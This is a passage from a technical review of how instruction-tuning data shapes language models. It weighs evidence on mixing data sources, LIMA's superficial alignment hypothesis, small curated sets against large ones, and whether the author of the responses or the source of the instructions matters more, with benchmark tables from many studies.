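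The trials that led to TuluTalk give more direct evidence about variety. Working with about a tenth of the data, TuluTalk's developers first filtered for quality alone. This cut the share of information-seeking requests to 12%, from 25% in the Tülu 3 mixture and 20% in SmolTalk, and the Llama model did worse on coding than when trained on either unfiltered sample. They then relaxed the quality thresholds slightly to bring back neglected types of task, which added 3,000 examples. GSM8K rose from 66.6% to 69.5%, and HumanEval rose from 48.8% to 51.2%, a gain of four problems. IFEval fell slightly, although they mainly wanted to restore instruction following. The unfiltered SmolTalk sample still gave the highest average score. These trials mildly support the idea that a quality filter can do harm when it narrows the range of tasks.

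Work on specialised models shows the same trade-offs. *Fully Open Meditron* (2026), which covers training models for clinical use, reports that accuracy on exam questions, the quality of open-ended clinical answers and general instruction following each favoured a different mixture. But sources did not match skills as neatly as this view suggests. Removing a set of curated exam-style questions lowered the score for open-ended answers from 79.6 to 73.4, while removing synthetic case descriptions, which the developers had designed for open-ended questions, lowered it only to 75.5.

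*mSFT* (2026) documents a further weakness of experiments that remove one source at a time. Tasks in a mixture reach their best performance at different points in training, and removing even a small part of the data shifts those points for the remaining tasks. If the experimenter stops every run after the same number of passes, as Wang and colleagues did, a task may score lower because its best stopping point has moved, not because it needed the missing data.

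## The view that a small, carefully chosen set is enough

Combining sources helps if instruction tuning teaches skills that the base model lacks, but Zhou and colleagues assume that it mostly doesn't. Under their superficial alignment hypothesis, a model acquires almost all of its knowledge and capabilities during pretraining, the first stage of training on raw text. Alignment, their word for the later training that produces an assistant, teaches only "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can continue a forum argument, an exam paper or a patient explanation, and on this view tuning teaches it to respond to users in the style of the explanation.

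A model needs far fewer examples to learn a manner of writing than a body of knowledge, so the hypothesis predicts that a small training set will be enough. But success with a small set would not prove the hypothesis. If test scores depend mainly on style, a model could do well after very little tuning and still improve a lot on other tasks with more data.

### LIMA's 1,000 examples

Zhou and colleagues wanted prompts that varied widely and responses that all sounded like the same helpful assistant. Lengths in the table are averages in tokens.

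| Origin | Examples | Prompt length | Response length |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 117 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 119 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 12 | 1,811 |
| Reddit, creative writing | 150 | 34 | 274 |
| Academic tasks from SuperNI | 50 | 236 | 92 |
| Written by Zhou and colleagues | 200 | 40 | 334 |

Programming is the most popular subject among Stack Exchange's 179 communities, so Zhou and colleagues sampled more evenly across communities to include subjects such as cooking and travel. They took the highest-scoring questions that made sense from the title alone. They applied the score and length limits described earlier, dropped answers that referred to other answers, and removed links and images from the rest. For wikiHow, they picked a category and then an article within it, used the title as the prompt, and changed the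 usual opening "This article" to "The following answer". Popular replies on Reddit are often jokes, so they chose the stories and poems by hand.

The researchers often began the answers they wrote themselves by acknowledging the question, because this had improved results in early trials. Thirteen training prompts are toxic or malicious, and the responses to them are full or partial refusals.

The set is larger and less varied than "1,000 examples" suggests. Its responses total about 0.69 million tokens, a fifth of Alpaca's 3.4 million, although Alpaca has 52 times as many examples. The 200 wikiHow articles supply 53% of the smaller set's tokens, or somewhat less after Zhou and colleagues cut texts off at 2,048 tokens. Much of the text the model learned to imitate was therefore how-to articles.

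### Comparisons with Alpaca and commercial models

Zhou and colleagues tuned LLaMA 65B on this set and called the result LIMA. They trained for 15 passes through the data but chose a version from between the fifth and tenth pass by reading its answers to 50 held-out prompts. They could not rely on perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model, because perplexity on held-out Stack Exchange answers got worse during training while the model's own answers got better.

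In the main test, crowd workers compared LIMA's response with another model's on 300 prompts. GPT-4 then judged the same pairs. The commercial models are the versions available in April 2023. Figures are percentages of prompts.

| Compared with | People: LIMA better | Tie | LIMA worse | GPT-4: LIMA better | Tie | LIMA worse |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Alpaca 65B | 53 | 21 | 26 | 64 | 19 | 17 |
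| Davinci-003 | 44 | 21 | 35 | 54 | 23 | 23 |
| Bard | 33 | 25 | 42 | 27 | 26 | 47 |
| Claude | 24 | 22 | 54 | 14 | 23 | 63 |
| GPT-4 | 18 | 25 | 57 | 19 | 15 | 66 |

LIMA clearly beat the Alpaca model, which Zhou and colleagues had tuned from the same base model on 52,000 examples. Human raters preferred LIMA to Davinci-003 on about 132 prompts and Davinci-003 to LIMA on about 105, a difference of less than two standard errors. The paper's headline figure is that LIMA was as good as GPT-4 or better in 43% of cases, but most of those cases were ties. Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves and found 25 excellent, 19 acceptable and 6 failures.

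These results are strong for so little data, but they are weak evidence about which property of the data mattered. LIMA and Alpaca differ in instruction source, response author, average response length and number of examples. The commercial models also have different base models, so comparing them with LIMA does not isolate the effect of the training data. Zhou and colleagues did not tune LLaMA 65B on ShareGPT, Dolly or FLAN, which would have shown whether their careful selection was better than using another source.

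The test prompts also favoured LIMA. Zhou and colleagues split into two groups, one to write training prompts and the other to write 230 of the 300 test prompts, but they acknowledge that the groups had been in significant contact and shared some assumptions. Of the 50 prompts they graded by hand, 43 resembled a training example in format. They added 13 unfamiliar prompts to the other seven, and LIMA failed on four of these 20 (20%), compared with 12% of the original 50. The sample is too small to show whether LIMA is worse on unfamiliar requests.

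### Three ablations and thirty conversations

Zhou and colleagues looked for the cause in smaller experiments with LLaMA 7B. They generated five responses to each test prompt and had ChatGPT grade how helpful each was from 1 to 6.

In the test of prompt diversity described earlier, the model trained on filtered Stack Exchange pairs scored 3.83 and the one trained on wikiHow pairs scored 3.49. To test quality, a third model was trained on 2,000 unfiltered Stack Exchange pairs. It scored 3.33, half a point below the filtered version. Increasing the filtered Stack Exchange data from 2,000 to 32,000 examples left the score roughly level.

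They conclude that diverse prompts and good responses matter and that quantity alone might not. The evidence on diversity is the weakest because the two websites also differ in other ways. The quality experiment is cleaner because both sets come from the same website. But the filters selected for style and length as well as votes, so the half-point gain could come from better content, a more assistant-like tone, greater length or some combination.

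The grading scale makes this harder to sort out. The instructions given to ChatGPT reserved a 6 for answers made easier to read by headings, bullet points or numbered lists, and described a 5 as helpful but poorly organized. This scale is suited to testing a hypothesis about format, but it could easily miss an improvement in, say, the accuracy of the model's programming advice, which 30,000 more technical answers might provide.

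The most direct support for the hypothesis comes from adding 30 conversations with several turns to LIMA's training set. The original set had none, and in six of ten live conversations the model stopped following the prompt within three exchanges. Zhou and colleagues wrote ten of the new conversations, adapted the other twenty from Stack Exchange comments, and tuned the base model again with them included. The share of excellent turns rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 of 42 turns to 1 of 46. Thirty examples seem too few to have taught the model to converse from nothing. More likely, they trained it to use an ability it already had.

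Six examples with a prescribed structure, such as a product page with set headings, had a similar effect in early trials. After training on them, the model could write a marketing plan under the headings the user asked for, though none of its training examples was a marketing plan. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a few outputs but do not measure it.

Both results also show that the choice of examples matters more when there are few of them. Training on a thousand good single exchanges left a gap that adding 30 conversations mostly closed. This resembles the argument for mixing sources, except that the amount of each source can be tiny.

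### Small sets without careful selection

In *LIMIT*, Jha, Havens and colleagues made one of the comparisons that LIMA lacked. They tuned the open base models MPT-7B and MPT-30B on LIMA's data and on larger sets called Instruct, one for each model. The 7B model's Instruct set has 59,300 examples, drawn from Dolly and from conversations between crowd workers and Anthropic's models. The 30B model's set has 56,200 and adds mathematics, database queries and many questions about long passages. They tested the models on 34 benchmarks and had GPT-4 compare the answers the models gave to LIMA's 300 test prompts.

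On the benchmarks, models tuned on LIMA's data did better than the untuned models but worse than those tuned on Instruct, notably in reading comprehension. But GPT-4 preferred the LIMA-tuned models. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which it preferred each alternative over the LIMA-tuned model of the same size, so a figure below 50 favours LIMA's data.

| Training data | MPT-7B | MPT-30B |
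|---|---:|---:|
| Random part of Instruct (5,000 examples for 7B, 1,000 for 30B) | 40.9 | 20.5 |
| All of Instruct | 45.3 | 39.3 |
| The same random part plus LIMA's 1,000 examples | 65.1 | 46.7 |

On the benchmarks, subsets of Instruct that Jha and colleagues picked at random did as well as the full sets. This supports the claim that a small set is enough, but not the claim that it must be carefully chosen. In the chat comparison, size did matter, especially for the larger model, whose preference rate nearly doubled when it was fine-tuned on all of Instruct instead of 1,000 examples.

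Models trained on the small blends had benchmark averages close to those of models trained on the full Instruct sets, and GPT-4 judged their answers much better than those of models trained on Instruct data alone. A developer who wants good results on both kinds of test may need only 2,000 to 6,000 examples, provided they cover both kinds of task. Jha and colleagues trained each model only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. They noticed that LIMA-tuned models wrote longer answers with more bullet points, but did not check how much this explained GPT-4's preference.

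Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, tested careful selection against a crude rule. They tuned Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses and compared it with the same model tuned on other sets. One set contained 1,000 of the examples that GPT-3.5 had scored highest for quality, a method known as AlpaGasus. With GPT-4 as judge, the model tuned on the longest responses won 67.7% of comparisons with the AlpaGasus model and lost 15.8%. Against the model tuned on all 52,000 Alpaca examples, it won 72.4% and lost 15.2%.

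A model trained on the longest examples won 46.3% of comparisons against one trained on LIMA's hand-picked data and lost 28.3%. Longer answers don't obviously explain this, because its answers averaged 225 tokens and the LIMA model's averaged 212. With Llama-2-13B as the base model, however, LIMA's data won 44.3% to 36.2%. GPT-3.5 had given most of the longest examples a middling score of 3.5 out of 5, so an AI judge's rating of a training example can be a poor guide to how much it helps a model in training.

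### High-scoring and low-scoring pools

Later experiments applied AI scoring on a much larger scale. In *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction*, first posted in October 2025, Yang, Li and colleagues pooled about 300,000 examples from Alpaca, FLAN V2, OpenAssistant, Dolly and WizardLM, a set of model-written instructions made progressively harder. GPT-4o-mini scored each example from 0 to 5 for rarity, complexity and informativeness, and a statistical procedure corrected scores that disagreed with those of similar examples. The researchers put examples scoring 3 or more in a high pool and the rest in a low pool, then removed low-pool examples that depend on an exact layout, such as tables and code.

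The scores below are averages over MMLU, TruthfulQA, GSM8K, BBH and TyDiQA for Mistral and Llama. The averages for Qwen exclude TruthfulQA.

| Training data | Examples | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | 46.1 | 46.5 | 59.7 |
| Low pool | 123,786 | 45.7 | 51.8 | 65.2 |
| Random part of low pool | 54,888 | 48.3 | 54.7 | 66.9 |
| High pool | 131,247 | 50.3 | 56.0 | 68.0 |
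| Everything | 300,932 | 48.7 | 56.8 | 68.8 |

The high pool beat the low pool on all three models, by 2.8 to 4.6 points, so the scores carry some information. But using all the data was slightly better than using only the high pool on Llama and Qwen, and worse only on Mistral. Selection let Yang and colleagues discard more than half the data with little or no loss in performance, but it did not reliably produce a better model. Also, 131,000 examples is far more than LIMA's thousand.

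Differences of a point or two mean little here. When Yang and colleagues repeated the full-data training of Mistral and Llama with a second random seed, the two Mistral runs differed by about 15 points on MMLU. Most of the other figures come from single runs. The pools may also contain different shares of the five datasets. If so, the comparison partly measures the effect of where the examples came from.

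They also tried 11 automatic ways of choosing about 55,000 examples from the low pool. Random selection beat 8 of the 11 on Mistral, 6 on Llama and 10 on Qwen. Selecting by response length, which had worked so well for Zhao and colleagues, gave the best of these results on Llama and the second worst on Mistral. The methods might do better on a pool that still contained its best examples. Even so, developers cannot assume that every sensible selection method will reliably produce a good set.

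Rewriting the discarded examples worked better than choosing among them. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini merge low-scoring examples into 54,888 new ones, which gave the highest average on each model (52.2, 57.4 and 69.3). But when human annotators checked 30 of the new examples, only 14 met all five quality criteria.

### How the benefit of more data depends on the source

*Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023), which shares several authors with LIMA, challenged the claim about quantity. Its method starts with passages that people wrote for the web and uses a model to generate an instruction that each passage would answer. A version of the model tuned on 3,200 OpenAssistant examples then grades the resulting pairs, and only the best go into training. A second round repeats the grading with the improved model.

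In Li and colleagues' experiment, LLaMA 7B improved steadily with more top-graded pairs but not with more ungraded ones. With top-graded pairs, neither the 7B nor the 65B model had levelled off at 40,000 examples. These results support Zhou and colleagues' view that adding large amounts of poor data doesn't help, but not their view that more good data stops helping. However, Zhou and colleagues added more answers from one website, while Li and colleagues added web passages that brought in new kinds of task.

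To compare sources, Li and colleagues tuned LLaMA 7B on increasing amounts of each and measured the win rate against Davinci-003. They fitted the results with

$$
w = \alpha \log N + C,
$$

where *w* is the win rate in percent, *N* is the number of examples, and *C* is a constant for each source. The coefficient *α* measures how much the source improves chat as the amount grows. Humpback is Li and colleagues' own method.

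| Data | Type | α |
|---|---|---:|
| Humpback | OpenAssistant plus selected web text | 6.95 |
| WizardLM | Distilled | 5.69 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | Distilled | 5.40 |
| Vicuna (ShareGPT) | Distilled | 4.53 |
| OpenAssistant | Written by volunteers | 4.43 |
| LIMA | Forums and hand-written answers | 2.86 |
| Alpaca | Distilled | 1.99 |
| FLAN V2 | Academic tasks | 0.22 |

Each doubling of the data adds *α* log 2 to the win rate. Doubling GPT4-Alpaca therefore adds 2.7 times as much as doubling Alpaca, which has the same instructions, and about 25 times as much as doubling FLAN V2. How much data is enough thus depends on the source. Someone who tested only FLAN V2 would conclude that more data does nothing for chat, even though it does help with WizardLM.

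A source with a low coefficient can still be good, because the formula also includes the constant *C*. Most of the benefit could come from the first few hundred examples, with later ones adding little, as Zhou and colleagues would expect of LIMA. The estimate for LIMA is also less certain than the others because the set has only 1,000 examples.

AlpacaEval results that Li and colleagues collected for LLaMA 65B suggest that tuning on a small set gives worse results than tuning on a larger one. LIMA won 62.7% of comparisons with Davinci-003. Guanaco, which Dettmers and colleagues tuned on about 9,000 OpenAssistant conversations, won 71.8%, and Humpback, trained on 45,000 examples, won 83.7%. However, the models' training data differ in source as well as size, and AlpacaEval's OpenAssistant prompts may favour Guanaco and Humpback.

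### Later tests of the hypothesis

The superficial alignment hypothesis has stayed influential long after LIMA lost its standing as a chatbot. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) still describes it as a dominant perspective on what fine-tuning does. Researchers have recently focused mostly on testing whether a little tuning is also enough for tasks with correct answers, rather than for chat.

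Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, programming, instruction following, or questions that take several steps to answer. Performance *P* rose with the number of examples *D* as a power law, $P \propto D^{1/b}$, where *b* depends on the model and task. If *b* were 5, doubling the data would raise a score of 40% to about 46%. Performance kept rising past the first thousand examples, though each added example helped less.

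They then had GPT-4o classify the errors in the wrong answers. By its classification, formatting mistakes had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes continued to fall. This is good evidence that style is quick to learn, as Zhou and colleagues supposed, and that reasoning takes longer. It is less clear that the models were acquiring a new ability, because they might have been getting better at applying one they already had, as Raghavendra and colleagues mention.

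They also compared LIMA's data with 1,000 examples of the task in question, using Llama-3 8B. The model trained on LIMA's data answered 14.7% of GSM8K questions correctly, and the model trained on task-specific data answered 46.5%. On the multi-step questions, they scored 21% and 36%. Although both sets were small and equal in size, the choice of source made a large difference. Under LIMA's own judging instructions, GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-tuned model's mathematics answers 84.4% of the time and the more accurate model's 0.24% of the time, so a developer who relied on that judge would have chosen the wrong training data for mathematics.

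Another way to test the hypothesis is to restrict what tuning can change. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defines superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain by adjusting only its final linear layer, which turns internal representations into token probabilities. Adjusting this layer reduced a 7B model's toxicity score to zero. It raised GSM8K accuracy by only 10 points, to 14%, well short of the fully aligned model, and a gap also remained on TruthfulQA.

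In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), a small amount of tuning taught the one-billion-parameter model OLMo-2-1B the form of an answer. Its reasoning improved later, during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that these disputes persist because the original hypothesis leaves terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities" imprecise. They propose measuring how much information one has to add to a model to reach a given score:

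$$
C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\left\{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\right\}
$$

Here *T* is a task, *δ* is the target score, *θ* is the model's weights, and $P_\theta$ is a program that can use those weights. The complexity *C* is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches the target. A program might contain a prompt, a compressed set of training examples with the code to tune the model on them, or a set of extra weights. According to the hypothesis, many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one if it can use a pretrained model.

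The programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues found were often tiny. With no added information, their three pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. Another of about 500 bytes raised Olmo3-7B's score for translating English into French from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. Programs this small could hardly contain the rules of arithmetic or a French dictionary, so nearly all of the ability must have been in the base models.

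Reaching a model's best score can take a far longer program. SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, stopped improving on GSM8K only when programs reached about 6 gigabytes. This helps reconcile the hypothesis with Raghavendra and colleagues' results, since a few examples can produce most of the improvement while further gains need a lot of data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues deliberately set no threshold for how short a program must be to count as superficial, so their definition makes the hypothesis a matter of degree. Their measurements are upper limits on the program length needed, because shorter programs may exist.

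They also measured the effect of developers' full post-training. Before post-training, Olmo3-7B needed about 600 kilobytes of added information to reach its best GSM8K score. Afterward, lengthening the program beyond about a kilobyte made almost no difference. Extensive tuning thus greatly reduced the information needed to bring out the model's abilities, although part of the effect may come from GSM8K's training problems appearing in the post-training data.

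Each of these short programs was made for a single task, which matters when choosing a source. The mathematics examples came from MetaMath, an extension of GSM8K's own training set. A few examples can be enough when they closely match what the developer wants, but a general assistant has to handle many tasks. Raghavendra and colleagues' result of 14.7% on GSM8K shows that LIMA's thousand examples help little with a task they barely cover.

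## The view that the author of the responses matters more than the source of the instructions

Selecting or mixing examples usually changes the instructions and the responses together, so it doesn't show which of them accounts for a change in the model. Some researchers credit the responses, because the model learns to imitate only those. On this view, the instructions mainly serve to elicit the responses. A developer who accepts this could take almost any large, varied set of prompts and focus on finding the best author to answer them.

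Let $S(P, A)$ be the score of a model tuned on instructions from source *P* with responses by author *A*. The view then predicts that, for typical choices,

$$
\left|S(P, A') - S(P, A)\right| > \left|S(P', A) - S(P, A)\right|.
$$

To measure the effect of the response author, an experimenter has a new author answer the same instructions. To measure the effect of the instruction source, the experimenter has one author answer instructions from different sources. The size of each effect depends on which authors or sources are compared, and a comparison that includes a very weak author or a very poor source will show a large effect.

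### Alpaca's instructions with a new author

Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca contain the same instructions, but Davinci-003 wrote the responses in Alpaca and GPT-4 wrote those in GPT4-Alpaca. The table compares the scores that Wang and colleagues measured for LLaMA 13B tuned on each dataset.

| Benchmark | Alpaca | GPT4-Alpaca | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MMLU | 45.0 | 46.9 | +1.9 |
| GSM | 9.5 | 16.5 | +7.0 |
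| BBH | 36.6 | 38.8 | +2.2 |
| TyDiQA | 31.1 | 23.5 | −7.6 |
| HumanEval | 29.9 | 36.6 | +6.7 |
| AlpacaEval | 21.9 | 63.1 | +41.2 |

The chat win rate almost tripled, although the instructions stayed the same. With 805 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of less than two points, so chance cannot explain the difference. The other changes are much smaller and partly cancel out. The gain on GSM is 14 problems out of 200, about two standard errors.

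GPT-4's responses are also much longer than Davinci-003's, but length alone does not explain how the 2023 datasets rank by win rate. OpenAssistant's responses are longer still, yet the model tuned on them won fewer comparisons than the GPT4-Alpaca model. Dolly's responses are longer than Alpaca's but gave a lower win rate. These datasets also have different instructions, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the 41 points comes from length. GPT-4 was also the judge, and it may have favoured a model that had learned to write like GPT-4.

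### The same user prompts answered by more than 50 models

Feuer and Hegde (2025), in *WILDCHAT-50M*, repeated this kind of comparison with newer models and many more response authors. They took the prompts from WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations between ChatGPT-based chatbots and users who had agreed to share them. More than 50 open-weight models, with 0.5 to 104 billion parameters, answered the same prompts. Generating the responses took about 10,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips.

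For the main comparison, they tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 250,000 conversations from each of six authors. The AlpacaEval figures here come from a later version of the test that adjusts the win rate for response length, so they are not comparable with those for Alpaca. In MT-Bench, an AI judge rates answers out of 10. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

| Response author | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | IFEval | BBH | MMLU-Pro |
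|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 41.0 | 6.86 | 37 | 48 | 30 |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini (52B) | 25.1 | 6.05 | 26 | 47 | 29 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 24.9 | 6.23 | 34 | 47 | 31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.1 | 6.26 | 38 | 46 | 33 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 17.3 | 6.03 | 29 | 49 | 30 |
| Command R+ (104B) | 13.4 | 6.05 | 28 | 49 | 32 |

The choice of author changed the chat win rate by almost 28 points, the IFEval score by 12, and the BBH and MMLU-Pro scores by only three or four. The IFEval scores have 95% margins of about 4 points either way. An author's size was a poor guide to how well the fine-tuned model scored. The largest of the six authors, Command R+, produced the worst chat model, while an eight-billion-parameter Llama produced the best scores on IFEval and MMLU-Pro.

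Response length is a less plausible alternative explanation here than it was for Alpaca. On 80 turns from MT-Bench, the responses of Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B differed in length by about 1%, but the models tuned on their responses differed by 16 points on AlpacaEval. When Feuer and Hegde cut Qwen's training responses so that none was longer than Llama's, the average over nine benchmarks went from 0.400 to 0.404.

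The tuned models copied their author's formatting closely. In those 80 turns, Qwen used bold text 741 times and Llama 406 times. The models tuned on their responses used it 808 and 331 times, respectively. Bulleted lists and headings followed much the same pattern.

Abilities did not pass from author to tuned model as reliably. Feuer and Hegde found that the stronger of the two authors produced the stronger tuned model on three of six benchmarks, no better than chance. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B were essentially tied on AlpacaEval's public leaderboard, despite the large gap between the models tuned on their responses. In five of the 80 MT-Bench turns, Llama-3.3-70B beat the Qwen-tuned model where the Llama-tuned model had lost. In four of those five, the judge cited factual accuracy as a key reason for the Llama-tuned model's low score, so the small model had picked up Llama's style without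 all of its knowledge.

Feuer and Hegde conclude that tuned models readily pick up tone, clarity and comprehensiveness, but learn mathematics and world knowledge only from data curated for that purpose. The response author therefore seems to matter most for how a model answers general requests. A developer can't find the best author by looking up which model scores highest, so it is safer to tune a small model on a sample of each candidate's responses and compare the results.

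Combining authors did not help. A model tuned on a blend of several authors' responses performed almost exactly as one would predict from the models tuned on each author separately. The benefit of more data also depended on the author of the responses. When Feuer and Hegde trained on 100,000, 250,000 and 500,000 conversations, the gains tapered off early for the original responses, mostly by GPT-3.5, but continued for the three other authors they tried.

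Feuer and Hegde used these findings to build RE-WILD, a mixture about 40% as large as Tülu 3's. It contains 246,750 WildChat conversations with responses from Qwen2.5-72B, 99,800 training questions associated with MMLU, and 20,000 algebra problems from the Tülu 3 mixture. Llama-3.1-8B tuned on RE-WILD scored higher on average across nine benchmarks than the corresponding Tülu 3 model, with its clearest advantages in chat and instruction following. Feuer and Hegde credit the choice of model that wrote the responses, but the two mixtures also have different prompts. RE-WILD also combines three sources to cover chat, knowledge and mathematics, much as advocates of mixing recommend.

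### Human text, a model's own answers and rewritten text

Models wrote most of the responses compared so far, but Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2024) included text by people in *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*. They applied instruction backtranslation, the method behind Humpback, to passages from Dolma, an open collection of web pages. The response to an instruction could be the original passage, an answer that Llama-2-70B-chat wrote from scratch, or that model's rewrite of the passage.

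They tuned Llama-2-70B and measured its win rate against Davinci-003.

| Response to the instruction | 25,600 pairs | 51,200 pairs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original web passage | – | 87.4 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat's own answer | 87.6 | – |
| Llama-2-70B-chat's rewriting of the passage | 90.2 | 91.7 |

Rewriting improved on the human text by about four points. It also beat the model's own answers by 2.6 points, although the same model wrote both. The rewritten responses were shorter, averaging 468 tokens compared with 567, so length doesn't explain their advantage. When asked why nobody rides the train in San Jose, Llama lists eight possible reasons that would fit many cities, such as cost and safety concerns. Llama's rewritten response keeps facts from the web page, including that fewer than 1% of the county's residents use the light rail.

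The 2.6-point gap is less than two standard errors if we treat the scores as independent, so the comparison needs repeating. If the gap holds, the material the author has to work from matters as well as who the author is.

### One author answering questions from many sources

The strongest evidence against the view comes from holding the author of the responses fixed while changing the source of the instructions. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, did this with reasoning data, where each response contains a long chain of thought followed by an answer. They collected questions from 27 sources for programming, 21 for mathematics and 14 for science. Some questions came from forums and competitions, and others were written by models. They prepared 31,600 questions from each source, repeating some where the source was too small. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, answered all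 of them, even when the source already had answers. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set.

The scores below are averages over two or three benchmarks in the same field as the questions.

| Field | Best source | Score | Weakest source listed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Programming | OpenCodeReasoning (competition problems) | 27.5 | 7.0 |
| Mathematics | OpenMath-2-Math (model-written) | 58.8 | 38.6 |
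| Science | Organic chemistry textbooks | 45.3 | 21.1 |

Even when the same author wrote all the responses, the choice of questions changed scores by 20 points or more. The best and worst sources of programming questions still differed by 17.2 points when averaged over benchmarks in all three fields. Whether people or models had written the questions made little difference. In mathematics, a human-written source scored 58.5, practically the same as the best source, which was model-written. Guha and colleagues found no clear pattern in what made a source good.

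In a later stage of the project, they kept the questions and changed the author. Averages are over all eight benchmarks.

| Response author | Programming questions | Mathematics questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| QwQ-32B | 44.2 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.3 | 41.6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 29.0 | 30.6 |

For programming, the gaps between authors were similar to those between question sources. The best and worst authors differed by 15.2 points, and the best and worst sources by 17.2. The two best authors differed by 1.9 points, and the three best sources by 1.1. These figures show that a poor choice of either can greatly lower scores, but not that one choice matters more, especially since Guha and colleagues compared 27 programming sources and only three authors.

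QwQ-32B was the best author of responses, even though DeepSeek-R1 scored 8 to 23 points higher than it on three of the benchmarks. This supports Feuer and Hegde's finding that a stronger model isn't necessarily a better author. The correctness of individual answers also mattered less than one might expect, since no method of filtering out doubtful answers clearly improved on keeping them all.

Other experiments in the project suggest that the number of different questions matters less than their source. Guha and colleagues compared sets with one DeepSeek-R1 answer per question to sets of the same size with up to 16 answers per question. For science questions with exact duplicates removed, the average score was 35.0 with one answer per question and 36.2 with 16, even though the second set needs only a sixteenth as many questions.

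They also tested whether mixing question sources helps. They ranked the programming sources by their earlier results and drew 31,600 questions in equal shares from the best one, two, four, eight or sixteen.

| Sources mixed | Programming average | Average of all eight benchmarks |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 23.1 | 39.9 |
| 2 | 27.3 | 41.3 |
| 4 | 24.2 | 38.6 |
| 8 | 21.8 | 37.0 |
| 16 | 20.8 | 36.4 |

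Two sources worked best, and adding more lowered the scores. But each step added lower-ranked sources, so the decline may be due to poor questions rather than variety. The advantage of two sources over one is also uncertain, because the single-source set scored only 23.1 here, while the leading sources had scored 25.3 and 27.5 on their own in the earlier experiment. The result does not contradict the case for combining sources that teach different skills, because all of these questions are about programming. The final OpenThoughts dataset combines 850,000 mathematics examples with 250,000 in programming and 100,000 in science.

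### Fixed-author tests for general chat

OpenThoughts measured reasoning in a model that was already an assistant. Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test for general chat, starting from the base model Llama-2-7B. They first compared existing datasets by training on 12,800 examples from each, with the original responses. They then replaced every response with one from Llama-2-70B-chat. Every training set also included the same 3,200 OpenAssistant examples, a fifth of the total, which probably made the differences between datasets smaller.

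| Instructions | Average length in tokens | Original responses from | Win rate with original responses |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Open Orca, FLAN-style tasks | 248 | GPT-4 | 74.2 |
| ShareGPT, real users | 264 | ChatGPT | 72.7 |
| Generated from Dolma passages | 69 | Web pages | 71.7 |
| GPT4-Alpaca, model-written | 25 | GPT-4 | 71.2 |
| Self-Instruct, model-written | 38 | GPT-3 | 65.1 |

With the original responses, most of these datasets had similar win rates, each with a standard error of about 1.6 points, and only Self-Instruct was clearly behind. The order changed when the responses to every dataset's instructions came from the same author. ShareGPT's instructions did best, followed by the instructions generated from web passages, with both ahead of Alpaca's and Self-Instruct's. Open Orca's instructions did poorly.

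Open Orca's fall shows that a ranking of instruction sources holds only for the model that wrote the responses. Open Orca's academic tasks are a narrow and repetitive set of instructions. GPT-4's answers, written in response to prompts that asked for reasoning, apparently made up for this, but Llama-2-70B-chat's answers did not.

ShareGPT's instructions are much longer than those generated from web passages, so Nguyen and colleagues repeated the test with a sample of ShareGPT instructions whose average length, 69 tokens, was about the same as that of the generated ones. The result was worse than with the full range of ShareGPT instructions but better than with the generated ones. Real users' instructions seem to have some value beyond their length, possibly because they ask for more at once. ShareGPT's instructions contained an average of 6.2 distinct topics and intentions, as labeled by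 a tagging model, compared with 3.6 in Alpaca's.

In *From Macro to Micro*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) pooled 117,000 instructions from Alpaca, ShareGPT, Dolly and LIMA. They also replaced the original responses, using Llama-3.1-70B-Nemotron to answer every instruction. They tested whether it helps more to vary the instructions or the responses, but did not compare the four sources with each other. They measured variety by the number of topics, the number of more specific tags, or the number of different tokens of medium frequency. For each measure, they tuned Llama-2-7B on equally large sets that ranged from the least to the most varied. The table gives the change in score across that range, estimated by fitting a straight line to the results. A score of 50 means the model did as well as one tuned on 10,000 random examples.

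| Measure of variety | Instructions, 10,000 examples | Responses, 10,000 examples | Instructions, 30,000 examples | Responses, 30,000 examples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Topics | +2.4 | +0.7 | +1.5 | +0.6 |
| Tags | +4.9 | +3.6 | +2.1 | +2.0 |
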